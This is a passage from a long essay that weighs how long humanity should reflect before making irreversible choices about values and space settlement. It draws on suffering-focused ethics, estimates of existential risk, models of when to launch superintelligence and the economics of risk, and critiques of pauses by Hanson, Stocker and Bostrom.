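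The formula also assumes that reflection makes the bad outcome less likely. If reflection instead made it more likely by one in ten million, a century of waiting would do twice as much harm. Nobody could detect an effect that small, but reflection on this scale would probably have a much larger one, good or bad. Suppose it has a 51 percent chance of lowering the probability of the bad lock-in by one percentage point, and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the probability by one in 5,000, which is two thousand times more than the first row of the table requires. If the odds were reversed, it would raise the probability by the same amount. The case for waiting therefore depends mainly on whether you think reflection is more likely to help than to hurt, and hardly at all on whether the delay lasts one century or ten.

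People who reflected for a long time might still decide that enormous happiness justifies enormous suffering, and settle space without misgivings. Vinding is more hopeful. He suspects that most people already agree, at least on reflection, that suffering deserves priority, but he adds that the main difficulty may be getting people to act on this view. If he is right, a century of moral philosophy would do less good than its supporters hope, because people would spend it reaching a conclusion they already accepted.

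However, reflection may succeed more easily on a suffering-focused view than on others, because a society might learn enough to rule out the worst values without ever finding the best ones. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, whom Vinding quotes, compare creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, and think it could be easier to steer away from broad classes of very bad outcomes.

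### Why not leave the thinking to later generations?

Ord's plan for humanity puts safety first and the long reflection afterwards. By contrast, Vinding says we should deeply contemplate whether anything could justify so much future suffering "now, before we create such a future". He considers getting more people to do research on reducing suffering among the most urgent tasks of all.

Vinding's reasons support starting the thinking early and making the irreversible choice late. Once expansion is under way, it may be too late to apply anything we learn. Later generations may also care less than we do, and as the critics of option value pointed out, a society that badly needs to reconsider is unlikely to do so. So few people have worked on the problem that he expects the early discoveries to be fairly easy.

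Another reason is that some moral disagreements make no practical difference until the numbers become very large. Vinding gives the example of a view on which no amount of happiness can outweigh the intense lifelong suffering of 10²⁰ beings. Earth has no room for that many miserable lives, so someone who holds this view might act here exactly like someone who thinks happiness can always compensate for suffering. In a settled galaxy, the two might want opposite things. The same is true of a view on which extra happiness gradually adds less value while extra suffering remains just as bad. People who have never had to choose between these views could easily settle space according to the wrong one without noticing that they had made a choice.

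Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, recommends that suffering-focused thinkers cooperate with people who mainly want a flourishing future. Those who decide early that space settlement is a disaster might otherwise be tempted to block it before anyone else has thought about it. He thinks the two groups can agree on a good deal, provided civilisation survives. Both want careful, collective deliberation to guide the future, rather than blind economic forces. Both have reason to be cautious about technologies that would allow rash settlement of space, and to prevent a totalitarian regime from making itself permanent. Better technology could also remove some conflicts. Meat grown from cells, for instance, would spare animals without asking anyone to change their diet.

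Vinding mostly agrees. He argues that nearly everyone can support preventing the worst outcomes, and that acting against other people's values would risk losing the support that prevention requires. According to *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, people can share this aim whether they care about consequences, duties or virtues, because all three give reasons to prevent vast disasters with many badly off victims.

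The agreement may not last until the end of the deliberation. Two groups can both want a century to think and then disagree about whether to settle a single star. They might still be glad they waited, since each would have had a chance to persuade the other. But Baumann's list covers only what people should want in the meantime, not who should concede afterwards.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

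So far the calculation has added up suffering and compared totals. Some people think this misses the moral force of extreme suffering. They think gains to any number of others can't outweigh the claims of someone in agony.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that a view of this kind follows from premises that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living. The second is that however many good lives you add to the world, also adding enough slightly bad lives makes it worse overall. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that these rankings are consistent with one another, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the rankings.

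The first step is to show that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose a million slightly bad lives were at least as bad as one tortured life. Then ten million would be at least as bad as ten tortured lives, and so on up to any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the first premise. The same contradiction follows for any other number in place of a million. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives outweigh all the good lives you could add. Since one tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, it must outweigh the good lives too.

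Mogensen doesn't say that we should accept this conclusion. He considers, for example, the possibility that some lives are so good that they make up for any number of slightly bad ones, which would make the second premise false.

If we accept this view, whether it forbids waiting depends on what the wait is for. Suppose an irreversible choice would end all torture today, and people want to put it off for a century so that the happy citizens of the future will be even happier. On this view, the delay is wrong, because the added happiness can't make up for even one tortured life that the choice would have prevented. But if the purpose of the wait is to avoid a lock-in that would torture a thousand times as many people, then people will be tortured whether we wait or not. The view allows us to prefer fewer victims, and it gives us a strong reason to wait.

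Neglecting suffering is harder to defend than delaying an irreversible choice about values. If a society can relieve agony without making that choice, waiting doesn't require anyone to keep suffering, so the society can hardly excuse inaction by pointing to the importance of philosophy.

A stricter view might refuse to add up different people's suffering and instead compare individuals' claims one at a time. A person whom the choice would save from torture today has a very strong claim, while waiting might reduce the chance of torture for any one person in the distant future by only one in ten million. On this view, it wouldn't matter that there are trillions of these future people, so the break-even calculation would be irrelevant. This may be the best argument that suffering forbids waiting. But it applies only where the choice really would save the person today, and it would also forbid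 spending money to prevent a future famine if the same money could rescue one person now. Most people who are moved by the house with the torture victim would find that hard to accept.

Intuitions about particular cases don't settle the matter. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city owes its perfect happiness to the misery of one child locked in a basement. Some citizens leave when they learn of this, and many readers sympathise. Vinding thinks the story should make us hesitate to say that good lives can outweigh miserable ones. Mogensen thinks it shows instead that it is wrong to use a child in this way. He imagines a version in which the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy the city. In this version, he no longer feels that the citizens would have to rescue her. The philosopher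 Jamie Mayerfeld, considering a similar case by William James, still does.

A society that waits is more like Mogensen's second city than Le Guin's, since it learns nothing from the suffering that continues while it waits. Someone who shares Mogensen's reaction can accept some avoidable agony for the sake of a careful choice, whereas someone who shares Mayerfeld's can accept it only to prevent more agony later.

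Views on which nothing can outweigh agony also change how we should think about catastrophe during the wait. If someone in the future will almost certainly live a tortured life, these views seem to imply that it would be better if nobody were ever born again. Mogensen gives two reasons not to draw a practical conclusion from this. The threshold for a tortured life might be so extreme that we can't be confident anyone will reach it, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself tell us what we ought to do, since we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the ranking. Vinding insists on cooperation and non-violence. Still, Baumann acknowledges that preventing extinction isn't necessarily a goal of every suffering-focused view, so people who agree that a period of reflection should be long may disagree about which of its dangers matter most.

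## How much risk of catastrophe can a period of reflection bear?

For anyone who wants humanity to have a long future, the worst danger during a period of reflection is an existential catastrophe, because it would leave no good future for the reflection to improve. In 2020 Ord put the risk of one over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have a five in six chance of avoiding one each century, and its chance of avoiding one throughout a ten-thousand-year reflection would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million. Nothing people could learn from the reflection would justify that much risk.

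The table gives the chance of surviving for different lengths of time if the risk per century never changes.

| Risk per century | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 83% | 16% | 1 in 80 million | practically zero |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

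A 90 percent chance of surviving ten thousand years therefore requires a risk of about 0.1 percent per century, some 160 times lower than Ord's estimate. For a million years, the risk would have to be a hundred times lower still, and natural disasters alone might make that impossible. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 per year. If the risk were at that limit, a natural disaster would have a 68 percent chance of cutting short a million-year reflection, but only about a 1 percent chance of cutting short a ten-thousand-year one.

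### Danger from waiting and danger from acting

The risks in the table accumulate as long as the choice stays open, while an irreversible step carries transition risk only when someone takes it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to the dangers of a climb. Each day high on the mountain is dangerous, and so is each stretch of rock. Climbing more slowly means more days on the mountain but the same amount of rock. A climber who stops to rest avoids the danger of the rock for a while, but not the danger of being high on the mountain.

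Small monthly risks accumulate quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limiting each leading AI company to a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. A single company at that limit would create an 11 percent risk over a year and a 70 percent risk over a decade. The limit might make sense for a transition that lasts a year or two, but it is over 11,000 times the monthly risk that a ten-thousand-year reflection could bear.

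A short delay can still be worth a great deal if it quickly lowers the risk of the transition. In a scenario that Gan bases on the AI Futures Project's judgments, going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that matches top human experts takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first. Because its computing power keeps growing, the company could later develop AI as originally planned with a smaller share of that power and use the rest for more safety research. With a delay of no more than a year, the risk falls to 8 percent. On those numbers, the delay would be worthwhile even if it carried a 70 percent chance of some unrelated catastrophe. The result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Few people would expect a year of moral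 philosophy to achieve anything comparable.

### When should reflection stop?

Let *q*(*T*) be the chance of choosing well after *T* years of reflection, *h* the background hazard per year, and *d* the share of resources lost each year, which the earlier calculation put at about one part in five billion. If a bad choice is worth nothing, the expected value of waiting *T* years is proportional to

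*q*(*T*) × e^(−(*h* + *d*)*T*).

If *q*′ is the yearly increase in *q*, then *q*′/*q* is the proportional gain from another year of thought, which the simple inequality for one more year called *g*. As long as learning slows down over time, the best wait ends when this gain has fallen to the level of the yearly losses:

*q*′/*q* = *h* + *d*.

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, applies this idea to launching superintelligence and leaves out the lost resources. If research reduces the risk of a failed launch at a rate *r*, the rule is to launch once that risk falls to *h*/(*h* + *r*). This is almost the formula for people who care only about their own lifespans, except that the hazard *h* is human extinction rather than one person's death. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Under this rule, humanity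 should wait 38 years, until the launch risk is just under 1 percent. People who cared only about their own lifespans would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19 percent.

Binder also concludes that waiting forever is the worst policy if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, since catastrophe is then certain and even a very dangerous launch offers some hope. Binder adds that an actor who fears for its own survival will accept more risk than is good for humanity. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch at a risk of almost 9 percent.

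For a choice of values, nobody knows what *q*(*T*) looks like, so the following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose

*q*(*T*) = 0.9 − 0.4e^(−0.02*T*).

In this example, society has a 50 percent chance of choosing well today. Reflection could eventually raise that chance to 90 percent, closing half of the remaining gap every 35 years.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Risk of catastrophe during the wait | Chance of surviving and choosing well |
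|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% or more | none | none | 50% |
| 1% | 14 years | 13% | 52% |
| 0.18% (one in six per century) | 84 years | 14% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 112 years | 11% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 225 years | 2% | 88% |
| 0.001% | 340 years | 0.3% | 90% |
| Zero, so only galaxies are lost | about 900 years | none | 90% |

The limit is 1.6 percent because the first year of reflection, which is the most productive, raises the chance of choosing well from 50 to 50.8 percent, a relative gain of 1.6 percent. If the risk of catastrophe during that year is higher than this, even the first year of reflection isn't worth the risk.

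At a hazard of 0.1 percent, the length of the wait matters fairly little. Stopping after 50 years gives a 72 percent chance of success and stopping after 200 gives 73 percent, compared with 77 percent at the best date. But a society that waits more than about 590 years would have done better to choose immediately.

Safety alone doesn't justify a very long reflection. Once the hazard is low, halving it again adds only about 35 years to the best wait, because by then people have learned almost everything they are going to learn. The best wait would be roughly eleven thousand years if learning were a hundred times slower than in the example and the hazard were 0.001 percent a year, or 0.1 percent per century. People who propose such long periods therefore need to believe both that humanity can become extremely safe and that moral progress takes millennia. If progress is slow but the world isn't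 safe, it can be best not to wait at all. With learning only ten times slower, the highest hazard at which waiting is worthwhile falls from 1.6 to 0.16 percent a year, which is below Ord's one in six per century, or about 0.18 percent a year.

The example also assumes that a bad choice is as bad as a catastrophe. If a bad choice is instead worth 20 and a good one 100, as in the earlier choice between value systems A and B, there is less to gain from reflection. The limit then falls to about 1.1 percent, and the best wait at a hazard of 0.1 percent shortens from 112 to 99 years.

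Looking only one year ahead can be a mistake if the danger is about to pass. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a year for the next ten years and 0.01 percent a year after that. A society that follows the rule chooses now and has a 50 percent chance of success. If it instead waits out those ten years and then reflects for another two centuries, its chance is 72 percent. Waiting remains better as long as the dangerous period lasts less than about 28 years.

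The background hazard also counts against waiting only to the extent that the irreversible choice would end it. A world constitution enforced by AI might prevent nuclear war, so each year without one carries a risk that society could have avoided. A decision about who owns distant galaxies might do nothing to prevent a war on Earth next year, in which case the risk of war isn't a reason to decide sooner.

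### Recent estimates of the risk

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) put it at 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these figures come to about 0.08 and 0.013 percent a year. In the example, the best wait would be about 120 years on the experts' figure and 210 years on the superforecasters', so a sixfold difference in estimated risk changes the best wait by less than a factor of two.

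Estimates from 2026 focus on AI, and most are hard to convert into a yearly risk. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that AI causes a major disaster by 2050 at over 50 percent. That includes disasters far short of extinction. According to a Lancet study covered in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), malicious use of AI and nuclear war could each end humanity this century, but the likelihood of each is low.

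Some people closer to the technology are more worried. A senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic sees a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). A 10 percent risk spread over ten years is about 1 percent a year, which would allow a wait of 14 years in the example. Spread over the rest of the century, it is about 0.14 percent a year, which would allow a wait of 95 years. In a survey covered by *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers want to slow or stop developing the most advanced systems.

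Much of this AI risk is transition risk. If a society holds off launching superintelligence while it thinks, *h* should exclude that risk, except for the chance that someone launches it anyway. But waiting may bring its own dangers. Bostrom argues that if death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible but before anyone deploys it, they are more likely to rise than fall. Systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or set off a major war, whereas new medicines would take years to reach most people.

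### Does economic growth shorten the danger?

Stopping technological development doesn't remove dangers that come from what humanity can already do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The risk from each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent at it, so passing through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the risk from it. If humanity stops at any level with a positive hazard, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

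In their main model, growth also makes people willing to pay for safety. Poor societies adopt risky technologies because they badly need the extra consumption. Richer ones gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety, and the yearly risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls. With typical economic assumptions and a risk of 0.1 percent a year today, the risk rises for about another 25 years before falling, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

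These results depend heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, so people eventually put safety first and long-term survival is possible. If γ is 1 or lower, catastrophe is certain even under the model's optimal policy. Survival also requires that extra safety spending can reduce the hazard faster than new technology increases it. In an early version that he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth adds strongly to risk and research yields less and less.

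The weakest assumption is probably that governments will respond to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. Faster growth can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early version, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and will keep doing so however rich they become. That seems right about nuclear weapons, which the richest countries have had for decades.

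The case for speed is also weaker if the risk comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing them sooner doesn't change the total risk, and stopping altogether is safest. However, a later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), argues in its abstract that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

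This counts against a period of reflection that freezes technology at today's level, but not against one that postpones only the choice of values. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1 percent a year, a frozen world would have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. A society that kept developing vaccines and better ways of detecting new diseases while it reflected could have a far better chance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose restrictions on particular dangerous technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

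### How much risk is growth worth?

Someone might want to cut reflection short because AI could create enormous wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. In the paper's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. The average American values a year of life at about six years' consumption, so the risk from a year of using AI is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people grow richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

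How long society should use AI again depends on γ. If γ is 1, it should use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk. If AI is twice as dangerous, society shouldn't use it at all for either value of γ.

In a second model the risk comes all at once. With γ at 2, growth of 10 percent a year justifies a risk of at most 5 percent, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that a planner with γ above 1 should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Most economists think γ is above 1, so greater wealth alone is a poor reason to hurry.

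Longer lives are a much stronger reason to accept risk. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would rise from 5 to 29 percent. Jones finds that caring more about the distant future raises the acceptable risk further, to above 90 percent with very little discounting, because every future generation would benefit from the longer lives. But these figures compare using AI now with never using it, and Jones grants that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further.

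Spending money could also make the wait safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. That would be around $300 billion a year in the United States alone. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out most of the relevant effort, such as complying with safety regulations, but the gap is still hard to reconcile with a model in which governments choose the best policy.

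### Will the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to use that power safely. On this view, if humanity survives, the risk will fall and stay low. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe the present risk is high rely on this idea with little evidence.

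Thorstad shows how much humanity's survival depends on how long the risk stays high. At a constant risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. If nothing could lower that risk, it would make no sense to plan a hundred centuries of reflection or to worry much about who owns the galaxies. If the risk stays at 20 percent for two centuries and then nearly vanishes, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving the dangerous period. That chance falls to 11 percent if the period lasts ten centuries, and to about one in 70,000 if it lasts fifty.

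Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall are too weak. People believe risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. Greater unity among countries would help, since each would consider everyone's interests and not only those of its own citizens. But for a country that already contains 5 percent of the world's population, this would make safety at most twenty times more important, and optimists expect risk to fall by a much larger factor. Safety research can itself be dangerous, because a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

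Thorstad also criticises Aschenbrenner's early model for treating consumption as the source of risk, when people mostly worry about technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism because its hazard depends directly on technology. That answers the technical point, but they must still assume that safety measures can outpace new dangers, which the asteroid example puts in doubt. They also assume that governments will pay for those measures, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

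Neither side has shown whether the risk will fall. Thorstad gives good reasons not to count on a fall, but they aren't evidence that the risk will stay high. For a society deciding how long to reflect, it matters even more whether the risk can fall before anyone makes an irreversible choice. If it can, the society should get through the dangerous period first and do most of its reflection afterwards. If only an irreversible choice would end the danger, the stopping rule applies in full and allows little more than a decade of reflection at a hazard of 1 percent a year.

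### Can safety come first?

Ord placed the long reflection after existential security because a society at today's level of risk is unlikely to get through thousands of years of reflection without a catastrophe. Reaching existential security requires the risk to fall quickly. If it starts at one in six per century and falls by a tenth every century, humanity has about a 17 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it halves every century, the chance is about 70 percent.

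Many ways of reducing the risk don't commit anyone to a permanent set of values. Governments can monitor wastewater for new diseases, inspect laboratories or limit the hazard that AI companies create, and repeal these measures later. But such measures probably wouldn't bring the risk down to 0.1 percent per century in any reasonable time. In the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, even though policy is optimal throughout. At that rate, the hazard would take about 1,300 years to fall from its peak to a level at which a ten-thousand-year reflection would be reasonably safe.

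A faster route might be to give one authority the power to prevent every catastrophe, perhaps with the help of superintelligence. Thorstad mentions this possibility but leaves it aside as too complicated for a single paper. Stocker and Hanson's objection is also strongest here, because creating such an authority could itself be irreversible.

The objection matters much less for a shorter period of reflection. In the example, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, more than a century of reflection is justified even if safety doesn't improve any further. People could spend that century working out how to reduce the risk without settling everything else. They might create an authority that can stop anyone from building certain weapons but has no say over religion, the treatment of animals or the ownership of space.

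Even a narrow authority of this kind would have to last throughout a ten-thousand-year reflection, about twice as long as any state has existed. It would need enough power to defeat everyone who wanted to build the weapons, and its founders would have to ensure that none of their successors ever used that power for anything else.

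## Could the waiting period become permanent, or make thinking worse?

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that an authority strong enough to guard humanity through ten thousand years of reflection might also be strong enough to keep the reflection from ever ending. If he is right, a delay meant to prevent lock-in could itself lock in the values of a society that had learned to dislike change.

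Hanson starts from the fact that a society can change irreversibly without anyone making an irreversible decision. People's small choices tend to shift in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change that would be very expensive to undo. For example, nobody made an irreversible decision to build American suburbs around the car, but changing that now would mean rebuilding them.

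A society that wanted to prevent all changes of this kind for centuries would have to control much more than weapons and laboratories. Governments have to stop a few exceptional acts to prevent a nuclear war, but to prevent gradual change they would have to supervise what billions of people buy, build and teach their children. Hanson thinks only a true world government could do that.

Life under such a government would then change what people want. Generations would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as the right way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could block every proposal to end it, so the reflection might continue forever.

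The veto is the easiest part of the argument to answer, because the founders could choose a different voting rule. The claim that people would get used to stasis is harder to answer. One defender of the long reflection pointed out that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very little, so humans seem well adapted to a static world. That makes a long wait look more bearable, but it also makes people more likely to never want to end it.

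Some of Hanson's other views are hard to reconcile with this argument. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he doubts that even immortal rulers could keep their values fixed, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values a great deal. He adds that any power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Both points apply equally to a permanent reflection and a permanent tyranny. But they offer little reassurance to people who want to wait because they think lock-in is possible. If AI could preserve a dictator's values for millions of years, it could presumably preserve a moratorium too.

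MacAskill acknowledges that preventing a thorough lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas, which he calls the "lock-in paradox." Hanson replies in his review that any power able to run a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, is a likely source of lock-in. He expects values to converge much faster under a central regulator than under free competition.

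How bad an endless reflection would be depends on one's values. On the total view, a contented society that never left Earth would be an existential catastrophe, because it would waste nearly all the value within its reach. People alive now might find it quite comfortable, as long as it didn't delay advances in medicine. For someone who shares Vinding's fear that settling space would multiply suffering, it might be one of the better outcomes.

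The earlier choice between value systems A and B shows how much this matters. Choosing now was worth 68, and waiting for reflection that is 80 percent reliable was worth 84. If an endless wait is worth *V*, and *s* is the chance that the wait never ends, waiting is still better when

*s* < 16 / (84 − *V*).

| Value of an endless reflection | Highest acceptable chance that it never ends |
|---|---|
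| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 19% |
| 20 (as bad as locking in the wrong values) | 25% |
| 50 | 47% |
| 68 or more | any |

### Would a static society think well?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could keep up a ten-thousand-year reflection, because many people would have to give up short-term gains and it would take authoritarian institutions to stop them from following their own interests. Stocker also questions whether there is a single best future to discover, and whether anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. Finally, Stocker asks why humanity would want to stop reflecting if it did manage ten thousand years of collective philosophy.

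A period of reflection might be fragile at first, when people still remember what they gave up, and very hard to end a few generations later, but it can't be both at the same time.

A more specific version of Stocker's point about the vacuum is that people might get worse at thinking if a long reflection also restricted economic growth and competition. Hunters with false beliefs about animals go hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. Without such penalties, ideas might spread mainly because they are enjoyable to believe or useful for punishing outsiders. Universities may already have a mild form of this problem, because an academic's career depends heavily on the opinion of colleagues.

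Growth also lets most people become better off without taking anything from others. In an economy that doesn't grow, one person's gain is usually someone else's loss, and moral arguments are useful for claiming a larger share. Many people in a static society might therefore use moral philosophy to justify what they had already decided they deserved.

One objection is that people go hungry or bankrupt because of false beliefs about deer or customers, not because of false beliefs about right and wrong. Slave traders, for example, made fortunes. Practical work may still teach people to follow an argument and change their minds, and these habits may carry over into ethics. Some moral questions also depend on facts, such as what happens when people are free to choose how they live. But these are only reasons to keep doing engineering, medicine and trade during the reflection, not to settle other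 galaxies before it is over.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is weak evidence for the worry about stagnation. It restricted foreign contact from the 1630s to the 1850s and may seem to have made no great advance in that time, but it had more than two centuries of peace, and in 1683 Seki Takakazu was already working with determinants, which European mathematicians had yet to develop. The end of Japan's isolation is more instructive, because it came when American warships arrived and demanded that the country open its ports. If the whole world adopted a static regime, there would be no outsiders to demand that it change.

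Migration could provide a check on bad ideas, because people show which societies they prefer by moving to them. But MacAskill has suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming so populous that it could dominate the rest. Such rules might force the most attractive countries to close their borders, which would make it much harder to tell which societies people prefer.

Gloor points out that many people become committed altruists because they are desperate about the state of the world. If a society solves its worst problems or puts them on hold before it starts to reflect, fewer people will form their values this way. He regards this as neither good nor bad in itself. It could matter a lot for suffering-focused views, since people who have never seen extreme suffering might give it less weight.

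Waiting could lose its benefit if a static society reasoned only somewhat worse than a dynamic one, even if reflection were still useful in general. In the choice between A and B, the whole benefit of waiting disappeared when the reliability of reflection fell from 80 to 60 percent.

### Always one more year

A period of reflection could also go on forever even if nobody has a veto or prefers stasis. Bostrom describes two ways this might happen with the launch of superintelligence. The first is that people often mind something unpleasant far more if it happens today than if it happens tomorrow. For example, a swimmer who means to get into cold water keeps putting it off. Explaining this by ordinary impatience would require a discount rate of about 50 percent per minute, which would be absurd anywhere else. People may likewise postpone the launch when its date arrives, and postpone it again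 on the next date.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending a period of reflection would cause an upheaval that does 10 units of harm, and that each further year of waiting does 3. People who give harm after this year only half weight would count another year's wait as 3 and a later upheaval as 5. That total of 8 is less than the 10 they would face by ending the reflection now, so they wait. Next year they make the same comparison and wait again. After ten years they have suffered 30 units of harm to avoid 10, which they will still face if they ever stop waiting.

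The second way can happen even if everyone is consistent. The healthy 20-year-old in Bostrom's model of lifespan wanted to wait about 28 years, until the risk of a fatal launch had fallen from 50 to 2.6 percent. But by then other people may be in charge. If they are also healthy 20-year-olds, a launch would carry a 2.6 percent risk of killing them without lowering their death rate. They would want to wait until they were older, and so might the people who replaced them.

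Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent the waiting period from becoming permanent, because someone would launch anyway. He is more worried about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A long reflection would probably need one of these.

The second problem could be worse for a choice of values. People who decide to launch a machine can hope to enjoy the results. If the choice is about galaxies millions of years' travel away, nobody in office will live to see most of the results, but they will have to live with the quarrel over how to divide the galaxies, so they will usually find it easier to commission another century of study.

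### Other ways a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In one, governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian. In another, the work continues elsewhere, in secret or among less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. A short moratorium might also become permanent in practice without a formal decision to make it so. The pause might also come too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped.

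Stricter enforcement makes some of these failures less likely and others more likely. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause:

- The leading developer could use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at a few months.
- A government could impose a moratorium. That could last longer, and he thinks it would be harder to lift if it came from a mass movement that had made the very idea of superintelligence shameful.
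- Countries could agree on a worldwide prohibition. If it were watertight, nobody could carry on elsewhere, but for the same reason it would be the most likely of the three to become permanent.

A delay in claiming distant galaxies would almost have to be of the third kind. If a single small probe could take a galaxy and hold it, one unnoticed launch might defeat the delay's purpose. So the kind of pause that would do most to prevent lock-in in space is also the kind Bostrom considers most likely to last forever.

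### Which decisions have to wait?

Defenders of the long reflection reply that Hanson is attacking a plan nobody proposed. In a forum discussion of his argument, one commenter said a long reflection could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it forbade those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. On this reading, people could keep building suburbs. In an interview quoted by MichaelA, MacAskill likewise wanted as little as possible fixed in advance. Ord favours the bare minimum of binding international rules.

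The counter-argument is that people could undo almost anything except extinction with enough resources, so requiring choices to be "reversible in principle" rules out almost nothing. That seems right about most social change, but not about space. A probe travelling close to the speed of light would soon be impossible to recall, whatever resources were available.

The reply is weaker for some of the other decisions Ord wants people to approach with caution, such as using genetics to improve human biology or letting people take on new biological forms. Governments would have to regulate medicine and parenthood everywhere to delay those decisions. One commenter found it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 for the next few thousand years. Extending the reflection from space to the human body would probably bring in much of what Hanson objects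 to, which a reflection covering only space could avoid.

Even a narrow reflection requires making people safe first, so it is still open to Stocker and Hanson's objection that safety may itself require irreversible decisions.

Some defenders of the long reflection think the real disagreement is about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future run by emulations of human brains that work long hours and compete fiercely. Several commenters found this future more dystopian than a long reflection, and one argued that Hanson opposes the reflection because he has little interest in making the future good by present human standards. Hanson answered that he does have values, and that the book's world contains more of what he cares about than today's world. He prefers it to an endless reflection. When someone asked about a reflection that ended after a century, he was not confident that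 the constraints people imposed afterwards would improve later ages.

Hanson may find the alternative to waiting more attractive than his critics do because his values differ from theirs. But his claims about how a static society would behave don't depend on those values, so someone who hates the world of *The Age of Em* can still worry that a world government would never give up its power.

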